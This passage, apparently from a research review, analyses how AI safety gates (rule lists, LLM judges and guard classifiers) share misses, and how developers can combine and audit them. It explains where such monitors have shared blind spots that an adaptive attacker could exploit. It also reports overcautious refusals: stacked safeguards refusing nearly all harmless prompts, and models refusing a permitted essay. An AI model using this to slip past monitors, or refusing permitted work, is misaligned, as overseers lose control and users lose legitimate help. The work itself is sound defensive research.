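Adding the cloud pack also lowered the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n, from 1.96 to 1.71 on the held-out set under the strict definition. The pair had not become less safe, since the rules and GPT-5.5 jointly missed 7 actions both before and after the change. The number fell because the rules missed fewer actions on their own, which reduced the joint misses expected if the two gates' errors were independent. The measure is useful for comparing how much two gates' errors overlap, but a developer who tried to maximise it could reject an improvement.

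The list of 50 patterns misses six in seven dangerous actions, so anyone choosing gates by accuracy would discard it. But it catches two dangerous actions that all three Claude judges miss. Two is a small number, and every added gate can also raise false alarms, but this shows that a gate's own miss rate doesn't determine how much it adds to the other gates.

Rules can catch every error of one kind and none of another. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested eight rules and several LLM judges on recorded runs of AI agents with planted faults. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule checked the agent's final reply or the order in which it used its tools. A rule about order, added later, caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 other runs that the benchmark's own checker had passed.

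This all-or-nothing pattern may help explain Yang's result. Whether a rule covers an action depends on what the rule's author thought of, which may have little to do with how hard the action is for a language model to judge.

### How to count a referral

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, Haiku on 17, Sonnet on 12, the rules on 3 and Opus on 2. GPT-5.5 misses 8 actions (1.4%) if every "review" counts as a catch, and 55 (9.8%) if none does.

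GPT-5.5's miss rate depends on its human reviewers. If they stop a share r of the dangerous actions referred to them, GPT-5.5 and its reviewers together miss 8 + 47 × (1 − r) dangerous actions. Reviewers who stop 80% would leave about 17 misses, or 3.1%. Yang had no human reviewers in the study, so he reports results for both extremes, where reviewers stop all of the referred dangerous actions or none of them.

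According to Yang, the choice between the two reverses five conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour when referrals count as catches:

- GPT-5.5 is either by far the most accurate judge or an ordinary one.
- Its errors correlate weakly with those of the Claude judges (0.15 to 0.25) or about as strongly as theirs do with one another (at least 0.33).
- Adding it to the three Claude judges catches 21 more actions or 13, because 8 of the 21 were referrals.
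- In 12 statistical comparisons of rules plus a judge with two judges, the rules are significantly better in 6 or in all 12.
- Using a judge from another company seems to add a clear amount of independence or only about half as much.

Some of these changes affect the size of a result more than its direction. Even under the strict definition, GPT-5.5 misses fewer actions than any other judge, with 55 against 61 for Opus. But the choice of definition would matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for a fourth judge, because 8 of the 21 extra catches disappear if nobody is available to answer referrals.

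AgentTrust returns "review" when an action is doubtful, and also when it can't reach its judge or when part of the program fails. This is a sensible precaution, but a tester who counts all these referrals as catches would overstate how many harmful actions the judge caught.

### Where the rules stop working

The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions (53%) in the held-out set, compared with about 6% in the other two sets. Checking whether the layers' combined miss rate equals the product of their separate miss rates doesn't reveal this weakness, because the product already includes each layer's own miss rate. Even if the layers' errors are independent, a layer that misses 53% of dangerous actions will let through about half of those the other layer misses.

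On the follow-up set, rules with a judge significantly beat two judges in all 12 comparisons under the strict definition. On the held-out set, rules with a judge came out ahead in only 1 of 12, and 9 comparisons changed direction. Yang had planned to present the advantage of rules over a second judge as a main finding, but withdrew it. A developer choosing between rules and a second judge should therefore first check how well the rules cover the actions the agent will take.

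Most of the evidence that rules are more independent also comes from combining the three sets. Within each set, the estimates are higher for the rule pairs than for the judge pairs, but their confidence intervals largely overlap.

Labelling errors could also explain the rules' success on the first two sets. The same project team wrote the rules and most of the actions. If the team labelled some harmless actions as dangerous, several judges would allow them, and Yang would count these as joint misses. The rules, which the team had adjusted to match its labels, would block the same actions and appear to catch what the judges missed. This resembles Bae's problem of testing a legal program against its author's own reading of the law. The explanation doesn't apply in the same way to the held-out set, where a person outside the project had confirmed every label. The rules' advantage was much weaker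 on that set, but it also covers different subjects, so the two explanations can't be separated.

Yang's test on material from another research team helps a little. It used 558 risky pieces of code, all of which the gates should have stopped, and every gate missed most of them. The rules missed 431 and the judges between 336 and 407 under the strict definition. To compare these results with the main ones, Yang used a scale on which 0 is the floor and 1 is independence:

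| | Main test | Other team's code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The rules still shared fewer misses with the judges than the judges shared with one another, so the team's labels probably don't fully explain the shared misses. But the rules' overlap with the judges was about midway between the judges' overlap with one another and the overlap expected if the rules and judges missed cases independently.

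None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the gates. Such an attacker would look for actions that every gate misses, so an average over a fixed collection of actions doesn't limit how often an attack would succeed. Yang cites an earlier study by Alotaibi and colleagues that tested seven chatbot defences against an adaptive attacker. All 15 measurable pairs of defences had positively correlated failures, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75. However, all seven defences depended on the same language model, so the study doesn't show how strongly failures would correlate between gates as different as rules and judges.

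### Why judges miss the same actions

Judges may miss the same actions because some actions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap this explains. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty as the share of other gates that missed it.

Difficulty explained less of the excess joint misses when Yang included the rules in the measure of difficulty. Under the strict definition, the share fell from 61.8% with only the other two judges to 48.1% with the rules added. With "review" counted as caught, it fell from 53.9% to 31.8%. The rules' misses are a weak indicator of what is hard for language models, so including them makes the measure less accurate.

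A better measure of difficulty might account for the unexplained part too, so that part is not evidence of another common cause, such as similar training data. Knowing which cause is responsible would not change how many actions get past a given pair of judges, but it would help predict whether a new judge would miss the same ones.

To test using judges from different companies, Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three sets. Under the strict definition, it scored 1.83 with the rules and 1.26 to 1.34 with the other judges, about the same as two Claude models.

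Language models also tended to make the same mistakes in a study of other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset with 71 models and four possible answers to each question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger dataset, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

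Kim and colleagues also looked at which models agree most on wrong answers. In the dataset with 71 models, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

Their measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how many joint misses there were. Two models could always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, yet rarely be wrong together. For a gate, the number of joint misses matters more. Agreement on particular wrong answers mainly suggests that the models share misconceptions and are not just making random slips. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement, with models that got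 a legal question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) directly measured the correlation between newer models' errors. LLM judges were asked which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Across all the leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

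Pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, had an average correlation of 0.07. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, which limits the highest possible correlation to about 0.5. The observed correlation was far below that limit, so the small models did make different mistakes. A less accurate system, like the rules in Yang's study, can contribute something that another strong judge would not.

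Wrong labels may account for part of the correlation between accurate judges. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and two judges are each marked wrong on 8% of questions. Even if their real errors were independent, both would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled questions, and the correlation would be about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation between the small models. This is weaker evidence about the leading models, because label errors would make up a much larger share of their few apparent mistakes.

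Guard models also miss some of the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested Jev, a safety judge, on 267 harmful chatbot responses, and Jev rated 30 of them safe with high confidence. Llama-Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 expected if the two models' errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

### Effective votes and equivalent layers

Several of these studies report an "effective" number of judges, which is easy to confuse with Yang's measure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The formula, which comes from survey statistics, uses the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

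effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question on average.

The formula measures how much information an average of the votes contains, while Yang's measure describes how often every gate misses at once. The results are similar for Haiku and Opus, at 1.40 effective votes and 1.32 multiplication-equivalent layers, but they can differ widely when misses are rare. Suppose two gates each miss 1% of dangerous actions and the correlation between their misses is 0.1. They are worth 1.82 effective votes, which seems close to the 2 votes of independent gates. But they miss 0.109% of actions together, about 11 times the independent rate,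 which is equivalent to only 1.48 layers. So a small correlation can remove most of the benefit a developer expects from a second gate.

### Predicting which models will fail together

Developers could choose judges more easily if they could predict shared errors from something as simple as the models' names. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, a judge from a different model family did not make more distinctive errors. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

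Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If the answers contain the same patterns of text, compressing them together saves space. The distance between two answers, x and y, is:

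distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C is the size after compression and xy is the two answers joined together. If x and y compress to 400 and 500 bytes, and together to 600, the distance is (600 − 400) / 500, or 0.4. If together they take 850, it is 0.9.

Two answers can also be close just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the distances between shuffled answers didn't predict.

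They then gave the same models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. Models that were further apart tended to give the same wrong answer less often, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The rank correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks and averaged −0.216. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant. Pairs whose answers were similar in meaning were no more likely to share errors than other pairs.

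The prediction is too weak to choose a particular pair of judges with confidence. A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs, and on six of the ten benchmarks the data were too imprecise to rule out zero association. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to recognize dangerous actions, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a combined system. The method also can't compare a judge with a set of rules, because a set of rules produces no written answers. A developer with a few hundred labelled dangerous actions can directly count how many of them any two gates both miss.

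## What is gained and lost by combining verdicts

A company that runs several classifiers on the same output has to turn their verdicts into one decision. It can block the output if any classifier flags it, if most do, or only if all do. It can also ask a human to settle the disagreements.

### Any, most or all

Suppose three safety classifiers each miss 10% of unsafe outputs and flag 2% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of unsafe outputs, and at least one flags 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of safe ones.

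Now suppose the same classifiers share most of their errors. All three miss the same 8% of unsafe outputs, and each misses another 2% that the other two catch. All three also flag the same 1.6% of safe outputs, and each flags another 0.4% alone. The individual error rates haven't changed, but the results of each policy have:

| Policy | Unsafe outputs missed (independent errors) | Unsafe outputs missed (shared errors) | Safe outputs blocked (independent errors) | Safe outputs blocked (shared errors) |
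|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Block if any flags | 0.1% | 8% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Block if most flag | 2.8% | 8% | 0.12% | 1.6% |
| Block if all flag | 27.1% | 14% | 0.0008% | 1.6% |

If the company blocks an output whenever any classifier flags it, classifiers that share errors let through 80 times as many unsafe outputs but raise about half as many false alarms. With 100 unsafe outputs in 10,000, the company would miss 8 unsafe outputs instead of 0.1 and wrongly block 277 safe ones instead of 582. It would make about half as many mistakes in total, so a measure that counts all mistakes equally would favour the classifiers with shared errors.

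Classifiers can share false alarms without sharing misses. That is the best combination for blocking every output that at least one classifier flags, because the company would miss 0.1% of unsafe outputs and block only 2.8% of safe ones. A majority vote gets worse when classifiers share either type of error. In the example with shared errors, it is only slightly better than one classifier.

Hossain and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 98.2% by majority vote, but these three reached 93.3%. On another benchmark they averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

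Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy on the first benchmark from 90.0% to 91.5%. Some of that gain may come from the change to an odd number of judges, because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as errors.

### Seven safeguards on harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much false alarms overlap, using seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an openly available chatbot. A guard model and two probes of the chatbot's internal activations were trained on examples. Two filters applied thresholds to statistics of the prompt's text. The last two returned no verdict. One added an instruction that encouraged the chatbot to refuse. The other sent the chatbot several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, grouped the responses into refusals and replies, and returned one from the larger group.

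Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, counting a refusal whether it came from the safeguard or the chatbot. The most restrictive safeguard led to 39 refusals. Sixty prompts were refused in at least one of the seven tests, compared with 81 expected if the refusals were independent. Because the refusals overlap, combining the safeguards seems to block far fewer harmless prompts than it otherwise would.

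However, the chatbot refused 8 of these prompts without any safeguard, and those refusals count against every safeguard. If all seven tests include the same 8 prompts and the remaining refusals are independent, the expected total falls from 81 to 68. More than half of the apparent overlap could therefore come from the chatbot itself. The remaining difference, also 8 prompts, is within the uncertainty of a test with 100 prompts, so the overlap is weak evidence that the safeguards share false alarms.

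When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83 prompts: the 60 already mentioned and 23 that it had never refused with only one safeguard running. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398, although it had refused only 90% of them in the separate tests.

The extra refusals came from the safeguards that change what the chatbot receives. In the full system, the chatbot gets both the altered copies and the instruction that encourages refusals. It may answer a prompt after either change alone but refuse after both. Removing the guard model lowered the total only from 83 to 82, which fits this explanation. The rates in the first table apply only if every classifier receives the same input, unchanged by the others.

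### Sending disagreements to a person

Suppose the company relies on classifier A and uses the others to find A's mistakes, sending every disagreement to a reviewer. The next table extends the earlier example to more classifiers with the same error rates. In the shared case, every added classifier makes the same common errors as A and a few of its own.

| Classifiers | A's misses sent to review (independent errors) | Safe outputs sent to review (independent errors) | A's misses sent to review (shared errors) | Safe outputs sent to review (shared errors) |
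|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 3.9% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 5.9% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 9.6% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 18.3% | 20% | 4.0% |

In both cases, most of the gain comes from adding the second classifier. When the classifiers share errors, each one after the second exposes none of A's remaining misses and adds about 40 harmless outputs per 10,000 to the reviewer's queue.

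A reviewer who reads only the inputs on which classifiers disagree never sees a joint miss, because the classifiers all return "allow". Kohli's nine judges were all right on 290 of 1,000 questions and all wrong on 51, so the reviewer would have to read at least 659 questions. If the judges gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51, those errors would make up 15% of the unanimous verdicts, and the reviewer would see none of them. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, but the reviewer would not find those either.

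The company could look for joint misses by checking a random sample of the outputs that every classifier allows. When three classifiers share errors, all three allow about 9,630 of every 10,000 outputs, and 8 of those are unsafe. The company would have to check about 3,000 of the allowed outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe output. It would probably learn more from writing harmful examples that differ from those its classifiers already catch.

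### When a disagreement is worth reviewing

A reviewer's time also costs money, and Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, shows that the most contested cases are not necessarily the best use of it. The study used 142,658 online comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav treated that share, p, as the probability that the comment was toxic and set three costs:

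- leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, so the expected cost of leaving a comment is 5p
- removing a harmless comment costs 1, so the expected cost of removing a comment is 1 − p
- sending a comment to a person costs 0.5

If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it carries a loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so a review has no benefit. If one rater in six calls it toxic, leaving it and removing it each carry a loss of 0.83, and a review reduces that loss by 0.33. With these losses, a review is worthwhile only when between 10% and 50% of raters call the comment toxic. The benefit is greatest at one in six, where most raters agree that the comment is harmless.

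Yadav then tested two ways to choose comments for review, using a cheap commercial model that outputs probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The first used the model's uncertainty about whether a comment was toxic. The second averaged its uncertainty over six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult. The second method was much better at finding comments that divided the raters, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.46 for the first, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

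But the narrower questions hardly reduced costs. The average cost over all possible numbers of reviews was 0.542 with this method, 0.546 with a random choice, 0.504 with the single question and 0.417 with an ideal choice.

The single question did better partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic. Choosing the comments closest to 50% therefore selected many whose actual probability was close to one in six, where reviews save most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing comments near 50% (0.554) was worse than choosing at random. The single question still did better under 12 of 15 combinations of costs, but the narrower questions did better when a missed toxic comment cost only twice as much as a wrongful removal.

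These results come from one model's uncertainty, not from disagreement between separately built classifiers. The cost calculation applies to both, however. With the three invented classifiers, independent errors and 100 unsafe outputs in 10,000:

- 573 outputs have exactly one flag, and about 3 of them (0.5%) are unsafe
- 36 outputs have exactly two flags, and about 24 of them (68%) are unsafe

At Yadav's prices, neither group is worth reviewing, so the company should allow outputs with one flag and block those with two, which is a majority vote. If a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm, all 573 outputs with one flag would be worth reviewing. A company therefore needs at least a rough price for each kind of mistake before it can decide which disagreements to review.

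Price may not be the only consideration. Raters can split evenly because they hold different values, and a 50% share then doesn't mean that a removal has a 50% chance of being wrong. Yadav recommends looking for disagreement when the aim is to give people the final say over contested speech. However, the method depends on suitable questions. On a hate speech dataset, the same six questions scored only 0.52 at finding disagreement.

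### Estimating accuracy from verdicts alone

Latent class methods try to estimate each classifier's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one of these methods for errors in patient records. Applied to safety classifiers, it works roughly as follows:

1. Guess which outputs are unsafe, for example by majority vote.
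2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each classifier misses harm and raises false alarms.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe, giving more weight to classifiers that seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Estimating the classifiers' error rates from their verdicts alone requires at least as many independent figures as unknowns. Two classifiers produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so the company learns only three independent figures. It has five unknowns: two miss rates, two false-alarm rates and the share of outputs that are unsafe. Hui and Walter solved this problem for medical tests with two populations that had different rates of disease. That gives six figures and six unknowns, since only the disease rate is new in the second population. With three classifiers, one population is enough,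 because there are seven figures and seven unknowns.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind Hui and Walter's method. The disease rates must differ, the tests must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent. For safety classifiers, conditional independence means that among unsafe outputs, one classifier's verdict gives no information about another's, and the same holds among safe outputs. If c is the share of unsafe outputs that a classifier catches, f is its false-alarm rate and π is the share of outputs that are unsafe, the share that all three classifiers flag is then:

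π × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Shared misses break this assumption and can make every classifier look better than it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages are unsafe. All three classifiers miss the 75 that are in Portuguese. Each catches 80% of the other 125, with independent errors, and none raises false alarms. Each classifier therefore catches 100 of the 200 unsafe messages, or 50%. The company sees only these counts:

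| Classifiers that flag the message | Messages |
|---|---|
| All three | 64 |
| Exactly two | 48 (16 for each pair) |
| Exactly one | 12 (4 for each classifier) |
| None | 9,876 |

A and B flag 80 messages in common, and C flags 64 of those, or 80%. If the errors were independent, C would catch the same share of all unsafe messages, so the method estimates that C catches 80%, and likewise for A and B. Since each classifier flags 100 messages, the estimated total is 100 / 0.8, or 125 unsafe messages. By this estimate, all three classifiers miss just one unsafe message, but they actually miss 76.

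The estimates reproduce the counts in the table exactly, so checking how well the model fits would not reveal the mistake.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in medical data. It analyses five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. Four were blood tests, and the fifth was an attempt to grow the bacteria from a sample. The table below shows the estimated share of uninfected patients who tested negative on each blood test.

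| Blood test | Assuming independent errors | Allowing shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| IHA | 87% | 76% |
| IgM | 65% | 55% |
| IgG | 76% | 65% |
| ELISA | 97% | 95% |

The model that allowed shared errors among both infected and uninfected patients best predicted the combinations of test results, though nobody knows the true figures for these patients. Shared errors are plausible because the blood tests work in similar ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives this similarity as one common cause of dependence between tests. It gives severity of illness as another, since all tests may detect a severe case more easily.

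Assuming that tests err independently can make a test look worse than it is. Keddie and colleagues simulated four tests that shared misses and a fifth that made its errors independently. The model that assumed independence overestimated the fifth test's false-alarm rate. Its 95% interval for the share of uninfected patients that this test cleared contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. The model probably treated infections that only the fifth test detected as false alarms because the other four tests were negative. If a developer used the same method to estimate the accuracy of a rule-based gate alongside four language-model judges, it might count dangerous actions that only the rules catch as false alarms.

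Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any. To do that with only three classifiers, the company would need some correct labels or another source of information, because the simpler model already uses all seven figures. Still, assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. In the simulations, treating one test as the truth lowered the estimates for the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. Developers who grade classifiers against a single language model's labels risk the same kind of error.

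### Finding gaps in written rules

Disagreement is more useful for testing the rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a chatbot to choose between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice. They scored how strongly the replies of 12 language models favoured each value and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

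Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes detailed rules for how its models should behave. Three of the 12 models, one of them from OpenAI, also acted as judges, reading the rules and deciding by majority vote whether each reply complied. The judges found a problem with all five OpenAI models' replies in 9.7% of the cases where those models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five very different replies all break the rules, it may be that no reply can follow the rules.

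Zhang and colleagues found a conflict between safety rules and a rule to assume users' good intentions. When a request could come from either a genuine researcher or somebody planning harm, answering could break the safety rules and refusing could break the rule about intentions. Whoever maintains the rules can fix this by stating which takes priority.

In a random sample of requests, the judges found a problem with at least one OpenAI reply in 23.9% of cases and with all five in 1.1%. In a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. Problems with all five replies were nearly five times as common in the second sample, mostly because problems with at least one reply were more common. When at least one reply had a problem, all five did in 4.6% of cases in the random sample and 6.2% in the other. These figures don't prove that disagreement usually comes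 from faulty rules, because the requests that models disagree on may be harder. Somebody still has to read the request to decide whether the rule or the models need to change.

Disagreement between the judges, whose Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, can point to a specific gap in the rules. For example, one user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the resulting reply compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because it left out well-established science. The rules required factual accuracy but didn't make clear whether an omission could violate it. The rules' author can settle this by adding one sentence and an example.

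Agreement can also hide a problem. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a search for disagreement would have missed the case. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals broke OpenAI's rules, which told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and included a similar example about a tobacco company. Their reading is open to dispute, since the rules also required accuracy.

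### The cost of harmonising rules

Two teams can change their rules to remove the disagreements they find. Suppose classifiers A and B each miss 10% of unsafe outputs and flag 2% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, they disagree on 18 unsafe outputs and 388 safe ones. The teams discuss every disagreement, reach the right answer 90% of the time and change both rule sets to match.

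| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 406 | 0 |
| Unsafe outputs missed by one classifier alone | 10 | 2.8 |
| Safe outputs flagged by one classifier alone | 198 | 43 |
| Unsafe outputs missed by both | 1 | 2.8 |
| Safe outputs flagged by at least one | 392 | 43 |

Both classifiers are now much more accurate, so a company that uses only one of them benefits. A company that blocks whenever either one flags has far fewer false alarms but misses nearly three times as many unsafe outputs as before. Before the change, it blocked all 18 disputed unsafe outputs. Now it misses 1.8 of them because of the teams' wrong decisions, plus the one unsafe output that both classifiers already missed.

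The company avoids about 349 false alarms for every 1.8 additional misses, so this is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 194 times as bad as a false alarm. The result is worse if the teams settle disagreements by having B adopt A's rules, because the two classifiers then jointly miss 10 unsafe outputs instead of 1, and neither becomes more accurate.

The makers of HIV programs face a different trade-off, because a doctor often reads only one program's report. A change that makes that program more accurate helps the doctor, even if it also makes the program's errors more like those of other programs. But greater agreement between programs is not by itself evidence of greater accuracy, as the revision of Rega showed.

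Teams can agree on what to block and still detect it in different ways. If they disagree about whether "dangerous" covers lye, the company can decide what it meant and tell both of them. They can then keep separate word lists, weights and detection methods. This removes conflicts over meaning without making the classifiers miss the same disguised requests, although any mistake in the company's definition will still affect both. To check whether a change has made their errors more alike, the teams can count the requests both classifiers miss before and after it, on labelled examples they didn't use to settle their disagreements.
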